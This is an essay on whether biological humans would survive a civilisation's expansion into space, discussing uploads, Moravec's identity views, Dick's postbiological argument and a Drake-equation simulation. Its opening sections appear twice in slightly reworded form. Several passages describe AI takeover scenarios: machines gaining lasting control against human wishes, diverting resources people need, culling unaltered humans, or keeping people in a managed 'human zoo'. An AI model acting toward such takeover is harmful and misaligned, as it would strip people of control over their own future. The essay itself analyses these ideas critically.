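# Would biological humans persist as a technological civilisation expands into space?

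## The question, its terms and where it came from

The question is whether biological humans would persist if the civilisation they founded built machines more capable than they are and then spread to other planets and stars. Writers have raised versions of it since 1863, and novelists, physicists, roboticists, economists and philosophers have tried to answer it.

People have meant different things by humans persisting. Some may mean only that some people will still be alive somewhere. Space enthusiasts usually mean that people will travel, and live out their lives on ships or other worlds. Economists are more likely to think of the fraction of the population that is human, or the fraction of cosmic resources that humans own. Cosmic resources are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. People who worry about power focus on who decides where the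 civilisation goes and what it does there.

The answers can easily differ. Suppose that in a hundred thousand years Earth is peaceful and home to ten billion healthy people, none of whom has ever gone further than the Moon, while machines launched from Earth have settled every other star system in the galaxy. Humans have survived and are thriving, but they have not travelled, and their share is close to nothing. The physicist J. D. Bernal noted in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) that Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the sun's output. The galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so if the sun counts as an average star, people using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would have roughly one part in 200 billion billion of the galaxy's starlight.

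This future leaves open whether humans or machines are in control, and people on Earth might not be able to tell. The machines might be carrying out instructions from Earth. *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), by the historian of astronomy Steven Dick, describes a similar idea from the physicist Frank Tipler, who supposed that intelligent machines would settle a galaxy while a biological species kept control of them. Alternatively, the machines might run Earth as a reserve. Bernal imagined old-style humanity in undisputed possession of the planet, but in a "human zoo" so well managed that its inhabitants didn't know they were being observed.

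### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental task a skilled human can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and its advantage may involve more than speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, which thinks in ways humans cannot. He suggested that a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of experience, might never arrive at a single human insight.

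An intelligence explosion is fast growth in AI ability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI, so each improvement speeds up the next. In an industrial explosion, robots and AI build more robots, factories and power plants. Either explosion could be faster in some areas than in others. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, but they expect the biggest gains in fields like mathematics and computer science, where most of the work is thinking, and smaller gains in fields like drug development and particle physics, where researchers have to wait for experiments.

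A singularity is a period of machine-driven change too fast for people at the time to foresee its outcome. People often use the word as a synonym for an intelligence explosion, which is a mechanism that could cause a singularity. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann used the word for runaway technological progress in general. Vinge's essay tied it to superhuman minds, and he thought that without them the world would only get more wealth than it could absorb. If our models do fail at some point in the near future, nobody can say with much confidence what happens to humans in space afterwards. That limit also applies to Vinge's prediction, in the same essay, that the human era would soon be over.

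A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. Such probes matter because after 37 doublings, one probe would become more than a hundred billion, enough for one at every star in a galaxy like ours. An upload is a working software copy of a particular human brain. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, whether or not it is an upload. An upload that behaved exactly like its original but felt nothing would not be a digital mind.

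Dick uses "postbiological" to describe a universe in which most intelligence has moved beyond flesh and blood. He notes that it cannot mean all intelligence, since we are a counterexample. A postbiological civilisation may therefore still include many biological humans, and an argument that advanced civilisations become postbiological does not show that their founders die out.

### Uploads, altered bodies and the word "human"

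A biological human is a member of *Homo sapiens* with a living body. Somebody with an artificial heart or an edited gene clearly qualifies, but the boundary is harder to place in the future Bernal's book describes. He imagined people living ordinary lives for sixty to a hundred and twenty years, after which surgeons would move the brain into a short cylinder, bathe it in fluid, feed it from a mechanical heart and lungs, and wire it to new senses and a set of arms like a crustacean's. Later, synthetic parts would replace the brain cells until no living tissue remained, and Bernal thought that consciousness would continue unbroken. No single step in this process seems to be the one at which the human ceased to exist.

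Genetically altered descendants raise a different difficulty, because they could be as biological as we are but hardly *Homo sapiens*. An example would be a lineage bred over thousands of generations to live in orbit and no longer able to have children with anyone on Earth.

Uploads are harder still, because they might be the same people. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) described how a patient could become software without losing consciousness. A robot surgeon opens the skull, scans a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that models it. Relays let the patient switch between the clump and the program by pressing a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and moves to the next. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

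Moravec described two views of whether the patient survived. Under what he called body identity, a person is the stuff of a particular body, so the patient is dead and the program is an impostor, even if it sincerely believes it is the patient. Under pattern identity, which was his own position, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and anything that preserves the process preserves the person. He compared a person to a sentence, which remains one sentence however many books contain it.

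Duplicates pose a problem for pattern identity. Suppose a machine scans a traveller, takes the body apart and builds two copies in different places. Moravec accepted that both copies are the traveller. He held that destroying one on arrival kills nobody, but that destroying either after they have lived apart for a year is murder. Yet if each copy is the same person as the traveller, the two should be the same person as each other, and after a year they aren't. Moravec replied that the copies become different people as they diverge, and he admitted that saying when this happens is about as hard as saying when a fetus becomes a person.

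Body identity has the opposite problem. Its defenders must either identify the group of neurons whose removal killed the patient or hold that the patient died gradually while talking normally with the surgeon. They must also explain why the normal replacement of matter in a living body doesn't kill people too.

Moravec's scenario has always had opponents. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles was horrified by it, according to *Everybody has No Body* (2009), a set of blog notes on her book *How We Became Posthuman*. In *Uploading*, a sceptical essay, John Filiss quoted a 1993 passage in which Moravec conceded that the eventual mind could no longer be considered human. This doesn't quite refute Moravec, since a person might stop being human and still be the same person, but it does point to a weakness in his scenario. He expected uploads to trade memories until each remembered mostly other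 people's experiences, and eventually to merge into "larger, communal egos". If the pattern is what matters, it is hard to see what would have survived by then. So even if pattern identity is right that a person survives the upload operation, it gives much less reason to think they would survive the thousands of years that settling a galaxy would take.

I doubt any experiment could decide between the two views, because a good upload would insist it was the original person whichever view was correct.

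## The question, its terms and where it came from

Whether biological humans would persist as a technological civilisation expands into space is a question in long-range forecasting. It concerns what would happen to flesh-and-blood people if the civilisation they founded built machines more capable than humans and then spread to other planets and stars. Writers have raised versions of the question since 1863, and novelists, physicists, roboticists, economists and philosophers have tried to answer it.

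Writers on this question have meant different things by "persist". Some may mean only that some people will still be alive somewhere. Space enthusiasts usually mean that people will travel, and live out their lives on ships or other worlds. Economists are more likely to mean the share of the population that is human, or the share of cosmic resources that humans own. Cosmic resources are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. People who worry about power care about who decides where the civilisation goes and what it does there.

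The answers can easily differ. Suppose that in a hundred thousand years Earth is peaceful and home to ten billion healthy people, none of whom has ever gone further than the Moon, while machines launched from Earth have settled every other star system in the galaxy. Humans have then survived and are thriving, but they have not travelled, and their share of the galaxy's starlight is close to nothing. The physicist J. D. Bernal pointed out in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) that Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the sun's output. The galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so if the sun counts as an average star, people who used all the sunlight that reaches Earth would have roughly one part in 200 billion billion of the galaxy's starlight.

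It is still unclear whether humans or machines would be in charge in this future, and people on Earth might not be able to tell. The machines might be carrying out instructions from Earth. The physicist Frank Tipler had a similar idea, according to the historian of astronomy Steven Dick in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). He supposed that intelligent machines would settle a galaxy while a biological species kept control of them. Or the machines might run Earth as a reserve. Bernal imagined old-style humanity in undisputed possession of the planet, in a "human zoo" so well managed that its inhabitants had no idea they were being observed.

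### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any mental task a skilled human can. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and its advantage may involve more than speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, which differs in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would reach a human insight, even after a thousand dog-years.

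An intelligence explosion is fast growth in AI ability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI, so each improvement makes the next one come sooner. An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, in which robots and AI build more robots, factories and power plants. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect the biggest gains in fields like mathematics and computer science, where most of the work is thinking, and smaller ones in fields like drug development and particle physics, where researchers have to wait for experiments.

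A singularity is a period of machine-driven change too fast for people at the time to foresee its outcome. People often use the word as a synonym for an intelligence explosion, but an intelligence explosion is a mechanism that could cause a singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in the 1950s for accelerating technological progress in general. Vinge tied it to superhuman minds, and thought that without them the world would only get more wealth than it could absorb. If a singularity does make our models fail in the near future, nobody can say with much confidence what happens to humans in space afterwards. This also applies to Vinge's claim, in the same essay, that the human era would soon be over.

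A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. Such probes matter because their numbers can grow exponentially, and 37 doublings turn one probe into more than a hundred billion. An upload is a working software copy of a particular human brain. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, whether or not it was copied from a human. An upload that behaved exactly like its original but felt nothing would not be a digital mind.

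Dick uses "postbiological" to describe a universe in which most intelligence has moved beyond flesh and blood. He notes that it cannot mean all intelligence, since we are a counterexample. A postbiological civilisation may therefore still include many biological humans, and showing that advanced civilisations become postbiological would not be enough to show that their founders die out.

### Uploads, altered bodies and the word "human"

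A biological human is a member of *Homo sapiens* with a living body. Somebody with an artificial heart or an edited gene clearly qualifies, but Bernal's book shows how hard it is to say when a person would stop qualifying. He imagined people living ordinary lives for sixty to a hundred and twenty years, after which surgeons would move the brain into a short cylinder, bathe it in fluid, feed it from an artificial heart and lungs, and wire it to new senses and a set of limbs like a crustacean's. Later, synthetic parts would replace the brain cells themselves, and Bernal thought consciousness would continue unbroken. No original tissue would remain by the end, yet no single step looks like the one at which the human ceased to exist.

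Descendants with altered genes raise a different difficulty. A lineage that had adapted itself to life in orbit over thousands of generations, and could no longer have children with anyone on Earth, would be as biological as we are but would hardly be *Homo sapiens*.

Uploads are harder still, because they might be the same people. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) described how a patient could become software without losing consciousness. A robot surgeon opens the skull, scans a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that models it. Relays let the patient switch between the clump and the program by pressing a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and moves to the next. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

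Moravec set out two views on whether the patient survived. In the first, which he called body identity, a person is the matter that makes up a particular body, so the patient is dead and the program is an impostor, even if it sincerely believes it is the patient. Moravec himself held the second view, pattern identity, in which a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and anything that preserves the process preserves the person. He compared a person to a message, which remains one message however many books contain it.

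Duplicates are a problem for pattern identity. Moravec accepted that if a machine scanned a traveller, took the body apart and built two copies in two places, both would be the traveller. He held that destroying one of them on arrival would kill nobody, but that destroying either after they had lived apart for a year would be murder. But if each copy is the same person as the traveller, the copies should be the same person as each other, and after a year they obviously aren't. Moravec replied that the copies become different people as they diverge, and he admitted that saying when this happens is about as hard as saying when a fetus becomes a person.

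Body identity has the opposite problem. Its defenders must either identify the clump of neurons whose removal killed the patient or hold that the patient died gradually while talking normally with the surgeon. They must also explain why the ordinary replacement of matter in a living body doesn't kill people too.

Moravec's scenario horrified the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, according to *Everybody has No Body* (2009), a set of blog notes on her book *How We Became Posthuman*. *Uploading*, a sceptical essay by John Filiss, argues against Moravec by quoting a 1993 passage in which he conceded that the eventual mind could no longer be considered human. This argument is a little hasty, since a person might stop being human and still be the same person. But it does point to a weakness in Moravec's view, because he expected uploads to trade memories until each remembered mostly other people's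 experiences, and to dissolve in time into "larger, communal egos". If the pattern is what matters, it is hard to see what would have survived by then. So even if pattern identity is right that a person survives the upload operation, it gives much less reason to think they would survive the thousands of years that settling a galaxy would take.

No experiment is likely to decide between the two views, because a good upload would insist that it was the original person whichever view was true. The term "biological human" excludes uploads whichever view is right. Still, someone who believes in pattern identity could regard a galaxy full of uploads as survivors, while someone who believes in body identity would regard them as copies of the dead.

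### Three routes out of biology

People might choose to leave biology, machines might outcompete it, or machines might kill it.

Moravec argued for giving up biology by choice. In *After Life* (1989) he complained that a long life would lose much of its point if we spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He argued that better genes would not be enough, because an engineered human would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure and is very sensitive to radiation. Such a human would also still think with neurons that switch fewer than a thousand times a second. Dick reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil also expected people to give up biological intelligence voluntarily, without hostility. But this choice would end the species only if everyone made it, or if those who refused left no descendants. Vinge thought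 some people might stay unaltered, and hoped they would be treated well.

Competition could displace humans without anyone's consent. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), in passages collected on the website organism.earth, describes machines that can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, at which point human DNA is "out of a job". Machines do more of the work, multiply faster and take over more of the decisions, so the human share shrinks towards zero even if nobody dies early and the human population never falls. Whether people survive depends on what the machines leave them.

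Accounts of AI killing humans usually begin with an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, because killing people takes power. The AI systems would not have to hate people. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, dismissed resentful robots as science fiction. It saw the danger in AI systems putting the scarce resources that people need to live to other uses. Bernal had considered something more deliberate, in which the better organised beings would reduce the number of unaltered humans, in self-defence, until those humans were no longer a serious inconvenience. He thought settling space might prevent this, because there would be room for both groups.

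The routes may well overlap in practice. Moravec called uploading highly desirable on the grounds that people who failed to keep up with the machines would miss every interesting development. People who uploaded for that reason would be acting under competitive pressure, so their choice would be free only in a loose sense.

### From Butler to Vinge

Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived there, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machine evolution. In June 1863 he sent a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He proposed that humans were creating their own successors, and would one day be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, well fed and kindly treated but no longer in charge.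 This is succession, the replacement of humans by machines as the main bearers of civilisation, and Butler imagined it happening without anyone being killed. He also noted that machines would depend on people until they could reproduce by themselves. The letter is at least half a joke, and Butler ends it by demanding that every machine on Earth be destroyed.

Bernal applied the idea of succession to space. In his scheme, scientists and technicians, perhaps ten per cent of the population, would alter their bodies and leave, while most people stayed behind, much as most fish stayed in the sea. He gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of coming true. He doubted that unaltered humans would make good interstellar travellers, because the voyages would last hundreds or thousands of years and the people who set out could hope only that their remote descendants would arrive.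 The SF Encyclopedia's entry on Bernal records that the novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged the influence of Bernal's book in *Star Maker* (1937).

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It would therefore design better machines still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, with the proviso that it be docile enough to tell us how to control it. He also thought, wrongly, that one would more likely than not exist before 2000.

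In 1966 Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway extended the claim to all biological societies. (*Xenology*, a survey of ideas about alien life, identifies MacGowan as an aerospace computer scientist.) In a passage that Dick quotes, they wrote that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to complete control by them. The only alternative they saw was to keep the machines unintelligent and to destroy them or clear their memories at regular intervals. No one has ever had a second society to check this claim against.

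Moravec estimated the computing speed of a human mind by starting with the retina, which produces about a million results ten times a second. He reckoned that a computer needed at least 100 instructions to match each result, so he rated the retina at a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. He chose a multiplier between the two, 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second. The multiplier is a guess, as he more or less admitted. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed in a little over twenty years. *Mind Children* stood out for its cheerfulness. Moravec foresaw a "postbiological" world in which our "artificial progeny" had swept the human race aside, and he thought we could take pride in them.

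Vinge then brought the date within his listeners' lifetimes, telling a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought prohibition was hopeless because automation's military and economic advantages are so large that a country that forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Science-fiction writers had once been able to place posthuman beings millions of years in the future, in an age of galactic empires. Vinge said with regret that even interplanetary empires now belonged to posthumans. On his timetable, superintelligence would arrive before people had settled the nearest planets.

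## The argument that long-lived civilisations become machine civilisations

Vinge's forecast concerned Earth over the next few decades, and Dick applied similar reasoning to every technological civilisation over billions of years. He complained that astronomers listening for alien signals had pictured beings rather like us, only older and wiser. He argued that a civilisation even a few thousand years older than ours would probably have moved most of its intelligence into machines. If he is right about civilisations in general, ours will probably do the same, and biological humans will make up only a small part of whatever spreads from Earth.

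### Dick's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Alien civilisations could be very old. The oldest could have begun billions of years ago.
2. A technological civilisation lasts more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
3. In the long run cultural evolution outruns biological evolution, and it would have produced something far beyond biological intelligence.

It follows that if there is intelligence beyond Earth, most of it is probably artificial by now.

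The first premise comes from astronomy. Taking the universe to be 13.7 billion years old, Dick estimated that the first sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. He allowed five billion years for intelligence to evolve, roughly as on Earth, and concluded that the first intelligent life could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, or four to five billion years ago in our own galaxy. This is an upper limit on the age of intelligent life, and it doesn't show that any civilisation has lasted that long.

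His only data point for the second premise was our own civilisation, which has lasted about a century since it invented radio. He considered what might end it. An asteroid or comet big enough to bring down civilisation might arrive every 300,000 years, and mass extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs come tens of millions of years apart. A civilisation with a self-sufficient outpost in space could survive both. But his argument doesn't depend on such long lifetimes, because he thought a thousand years would be enough for machines to take over.

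The argument depends mostly on its third premise. The capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, while culture has gone from stone tools to computers, so it's easy to agree that culture changes faster. To explain where culture is going, Dick proposed the Intelligence Principle, which holds that cultures change mainly because people try to maintain, increase and pass on their knowledge and intelligence. Dick added that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He reasoned that people, groups and nations that know more tend to do better, and that *Homo sapiens* outcompeted the other hominids because it was cleverer. A society that could raise its intelligence would therefore do so, or endanger itself by refusing. He thought the structure of the human brain would limit what genetic engineering could achieve, which leaves AI as the main route. This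 assumes that machines can match human intelligence, which philosophers were still disputing when he wrote.

He then divided the life of a civilisation into stages, counting from the invention of radio or, almost equivalently, the computer. For the first 100 years it is biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years it is a hybrid, populated by cyborgs and genetically engineered people, and after 1,000 years it is almost certainly postbiological. He based these round numbers on forecasts about Earth by Moravec, Kurzweil and others. On this scheme we should be entering the hybrid stage about now.

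Dick concluded that only one civilisation in a million is biological. He supposed that a civilisation lasts a billion years and is biological for only the first thousand, a millionth of its life. Among many such civilisations of different ages, about one in a million would be biological at any given moment.

Machine civilisations would far outnumber biological ones even if most civilisations died early. If 99 in every 100 destroyed themselves at the end of the biological stage and the other lasted a billion years, there would still be about 10,000 machine civilisations for every biological one. Dick's figure of one biological civilisation in a million depends far more on the claim that practically every long-lived civilisation makes the transition. If one in a hundred of them stayed biological for its whole billion years, the biological share would be about one in a hundred, or 10,000 times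 Dick's figure.

### Schneider, Rees and Shostak

Several other writers have reached Dick's conclusion, mostly adding reasons to think that the transition is quick and that machines would do better in space. The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in *Alien minds* (2015) that the most sophisticated alien civilisations will be forms of superintelligent AI. She gave physical reasons in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020). Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. Skull size and metabolism limit a brain, but a machine mind could spread over as much hardware as it could find, keep backups, and survive an interstellar voyage that would be hard on anything alive. Judging from "the only example we have", she thought the transition might take a few hundred years. She calls this the "short window observation", according to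 Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots*.

Schneider uses "postbiological" more broadly than Dick does. In the Nautilus essay she applies it even to a creature that became superintelligent through purely biological enhancement. In her sense, a postbiological civilisation could consist entirely of living people with much better brains. She also thinks that a superintelligence might not be conscious. People need conscious attention mostly for new and difficult tasks, and a mind that had already mastered everything might work without it, as an experienced driver does on a familiar road. If she is right, the loss of biological humans could end all conscious experience, even if machines filled the galaxy.

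The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio made a similar case in the Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains, and that human brains may already be close to the limit. They expect inorganic intelligence to overtake humans within perhaps one or two centuries. Electronic minds would not need liquid water or an atmosphere, and might prefer zero gravity for building large structures, so Rees and Livio expect to find them in deep space rather than on planets.

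Rees also predicted, in *Curtains For Us All?*, that the change would begin with settlers on Mars, who would use genetic modification and cyborg techniques and perhaps download themselves into machines. Their descendants, possibly electronic, would then spread far beyond the solar system. This resembles Bernal's scheme, in which only the people who leave have to change. Rees's prediction weighs against the hope that biological humans will travel through space, but it leaves Earth largely unchanged.

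Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, which searches for alien radio signals, put the case most bluntly in *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?* (2009). He compared his 1977 home computer, which ran at one megahertz, with a laptop a thousand times faster. Horses, by comparison, took about 60 million years to grow from knee height to their present size. He expected a desktop computer to have the raw power of a human brain by 2020, or perhaps 2050 or 2100, and the power of the whole human species 20 years later. Twenty years is too short for that second step. Matching nearly seven billion brains requires about 33 doublings, which would take nearly 50 years at the rate he used elsewhere in the same talk, one every 18 months. The error hardly matters here, because 50 years is still very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

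Shostak did not expect people to die out. He thought we might become the machines' pets, "which may not be so bad". In a short article for Caltech alumni, he concluded only that most intelligence is nonbiological if biological brains commonly build synthetic ones. Air & Space Magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* reported that when he made the argument at an astrobiology conference, he admitted it was "a very speculative talk". The article also mentioned the objection that machines can become only as smart as their designers. That objection was never very convincing, since the people who wrote the champion chess and Go programs could not have beaten them.

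### The voluntary route

This could happen without violence. In Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which Dick cites, people willingly become uploads. On this account, the hybrid stage is a series of improvements that people want, which might begin with edited genes and implants and end with leaving the body.

Shostak doubted that people could stop at brain implants. He compared putting chips in our brains to putting a four-cylinder engine in a horse, and said that sooner or later it makes more sense to get rid of the horse and build a Maserati. That seems right for anyone who wants to keep up with machines, but someone who doesn't mind being slower has no such reason to give up their body after getting an implant. Kurzweil's route therefore explains how most intelligence might become artificial without coercion, but not why everyone would take it. Whether the people who took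 it would themselves survive depends on whether pattern identity or body identity is correct.

### A simulation with the Drake equation

Dick's one in a million is a single division. A more elaborate calculation uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, by multiplying seven quantities:

N = R\* × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

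In the Drake equation, R\* is the number of stars that form each year. The next five terms are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per star, the fraction of those on which life appears, the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable, and estimates of it have run from 1,000 years to 100 million years. Rees argued in *SETI: why extraterrestrial intelligence is more likely to be artificial than biological* (The Conversation) that we must reinterpret the equation because machines could last much longer than their makers.

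De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, ran two linked versions of the Drake equation, one for biological civilisations and one for artificial ones. Most of the values are unknown, so De Visscher used a Monte Carlo method, drawing each value at random from a plausible range, calculating N, and repeating the process many times. Star formation ranged from 1 to 100 stars a year, the fraction of stars with planets and the number of habitable planets per star each from 0.1 to 1, and the chance of intelligence from 0.001 to 1. Within each of these ranges, every tenfold step was equally likely. The chance of life appearing on a habitable planet had a median of about one in eight, but about a tenth of the draws were below one in 100,000.

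The two versions differed in the last two terms. The probability that a biological species would learn to communicate across interstellar space ranged from 0.01 to 1. De Visscher treated building an AI that could do so as a second step with the same range of probabilities, which lowered the bottom of the combined range to 0.0001. Artificial civilisations made up for this by lasting longer. Lifetimes ranged from 100 years to 10 billion years for both, but the median in the base case was 1,000 years for biological civilisations and a million for artificial ones. Each run had 100,000 draws.

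A draw counted as having other civilisations in the galaxy if N was above 1, and in the visible universe if N was above one ten-billionth. The table gives the percentage of draws in which each kind of intelligence dominated.

| Median lifetimes (biological; artificial) | Milky Way: biological | Milky Way: artificial | Milky Way: neither | Universe: biological | Universe: artificial | Universe: neither |
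|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years; 1 million years | 15.7 | 48.2 | 36.1 | 0.35 | 99.52 | 0.13 |
| 1 million years; 1 million years | 29.1 | 48.0 | 22.9 | 0.43 | 99.52 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 years; 100 million years | 3.4 | 75.0 | 21.6 | 0.008 | 99.97 | 0.022 |

Giving biological civilisations a thousand times the median lifetime nearly doubled their chance of dominating the galaxy, but almost all of the gain came from draws in which the galaxy had been empty. Giving machines a hundred times the median lifetime raised their chance from about 48 to 75 per cent. Artificial intelligence was also more likely than biological civilisations to dominate the galaxy when De Visscher made habitable planets about a hundred times rarer (25 per cent against 13). It was also more likely to dominate the universe when life was so rare that the whole universe was empty in 70 per cent of draws (25 per cent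 against 5).

Much of the stability of these results comes from the rule for ties. De Visscher counted a space as dominated by AI if it contained any detectable AI, however many biological civilisations it also contained. In the second row, the galaxy has a median of 68 biological civilisations and fewer than one artificial civilisation, yet AI still leads by 48 to 29. The effect is even larger for the universe. In the base case, at least 99 per cent of draws gave a universe with at least about 30 biological civilisations. If ties had gone to biology instead, it would have dominated the universe in over 99 per cent of draws.

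De Visscher defended the rule by arguing that AI would spread orders of magnitude faster than its makers, in long jumps at a large fraction of the speed of light, and so would be everywhere while biological life stayed sparse. That is a reasonable guess, but it is an input to the simulation, not a result. De Visscher also noted that the rule doesn't mean that machines suppress biological beings. The scenario behind it begins with a species that tries to maximise its own chance of survival by sending out self-replicating AI to find habitable planets and terraform them, so the machines dominate space partly because they are serving the species that built them.

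### Does anyone have to disappear?

Culture seems to change faster than genes. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, explain why with a formula from animal breeding, in which the rate of change in a trait equals h²S/G. h² is how faithfully the trait passes on, S is how strongly selection acts on it, and G is the time between generations. A human genetic generation takes decades, while a person can learn something and teach it to someone else within seconds. h² and S may often be higher for culture too. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives the examples of glasses and caesarean sections, which solve problems that natural selection would have taken many generations to solve, if it solved them at all.

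But Waring and Wood expect cultural evolution to integrate human groups so closely that the group replaces the individual as the unit that evolves. The far-future result would be a society that works like a single organism but is still made of people. They also caution against treating cultural evolution as inevitable. So the speed of cultural change gives no particular reason to expect a machine civilisation.

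Dick needs the Intelligence Principle to give cultural evolution a direction, but he has no theory to derive it from. He acknowledged that no theory of cultural evolution had won wide acceptance, and that even a good one could not predict our future, so we can only extrapolate current trends. Twenty years later, the field had grown a great deal but had not settled its foundations. In *Cultural evolution*, Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024) reviewed a survey in which researchers in the field rated the failure to synthesise their knowledge as their most pressing problem. They also found that researchers still use basic terms like "social learning" inconsistently.

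Even if the principle is true, it implies only that intelligence will improve. A society can raise its intelligence by building brilliant machines without altering any people, and the principle doesn't imply that those people would then vanish. Dick's example of the hominids is worrying, because the ones our ancestors outcompeted are all extinct. But chimpanzees survive, though barely, and bacteria thrive. The fate of the less intelligent group depends on whether the two compete for the same things, and on whether selection by growth rate eliminates the slower one. Rees and Livio doubt that the competition would continue. They argue in Scientific American that natural selection would play no part in posthuman evolution, so the machines need not be aggressive or expansionist and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives". If so, Dick's warning that the unimproved fall behind at their peril is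 much weaker.

People might also decide against replacing themselves with machines. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil may have underestimated such moral constraints, and points out that replacing the species is a much bigger matter than abortion, which has divided Americans for decades. But he argues that objections like Fukuyama's may matter less over the longer term, as the Intelligence Principle takes effect.

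This reply has some merit, because a ban on superhuman machines must hold everywhere for as long as the civilisation lasts, and one failure could be enough to end the ban. Yet a thousand years of cultural change could erode the drive for more intelligence as easily as a moral rule. Dick can answer that societies without the drive lose out to societies with it, but then his argument depends on competition again, and a civilisation with a single government might not have much. *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* accepts that cultural evolution is vastly faster than genetic evolution, but notes that calling it inexorable and amoral ignores recent human efforts to protect species and cultures for their own sake. A civilisation that made such efforts might well protect its founders. A ban on machines could also fail completely while a rule against harming people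 held, so the failure of Fukuyama's limits would not by itself end humanity.

Machines could also become the majority without the human population shrinking. Dick's argument is therefore mainly about the human share of intelligence, and it gives good reason to expect that share to become small if superhuman machines are possible and people keep building them. It has much less bearing on whether people survive, and it does not settle whether people or machines would be in control.

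### Extrapolating from one civilisation

The anthropologist Kathryn Denning described the underlying difficulty in *Social Evolution* (2009), which appeared in the same NASA volume that reprinted Dick's paper. She observed that we can place the sun in a classification of stars and Earth in a growing list of planets, but we have never found another technological civilisation to compare ours with.

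If our civilisation becomes postbiological, that will show that civilisations can, and there is no obvious reason why the physics would be different elsewhere. But a single case can't show how often this happens, or whether there is a common alternative that we would never think of. It is equally unclear what comes after the machines. In *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, Vinn (2026) disputes that technological civilisation is the final stage, and Dick allowed that something might follow AI.

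The only civilisation we know of has also not become postbiological. Schneider says that the transition may take only a few hundred years, "to judge from the human experience", but that experience includes the invention of radio and computers and does not yet include the transition.

Estimates of how many alien civilisations are biological are therefore not evidence about our own future. Dick got his figure of one biological civilisation in a million by applying forecasts about Earth to every other civilisation, so using it to predict Earth's future is circular. The De Visscher simulation doesn't provide independent evidence either, because its draws come from assumed ranges and not from observed civilisations. Evidence about whether humans will persist has to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of spaceflight, human biology or the behaviour of the machines themselves.

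## What it would take to send people or machines to other stars

Physics is the same for every civilisation, so calculations about spaceflight avoid the problem of generalising from a single case. They can show how much mass and energy a voyage needs, and how much more it needs with living people aboard. Since nobody can build a starship yet, these calculations rely on exploratory engineering, which means working out what a future civilisation could build using known physics.

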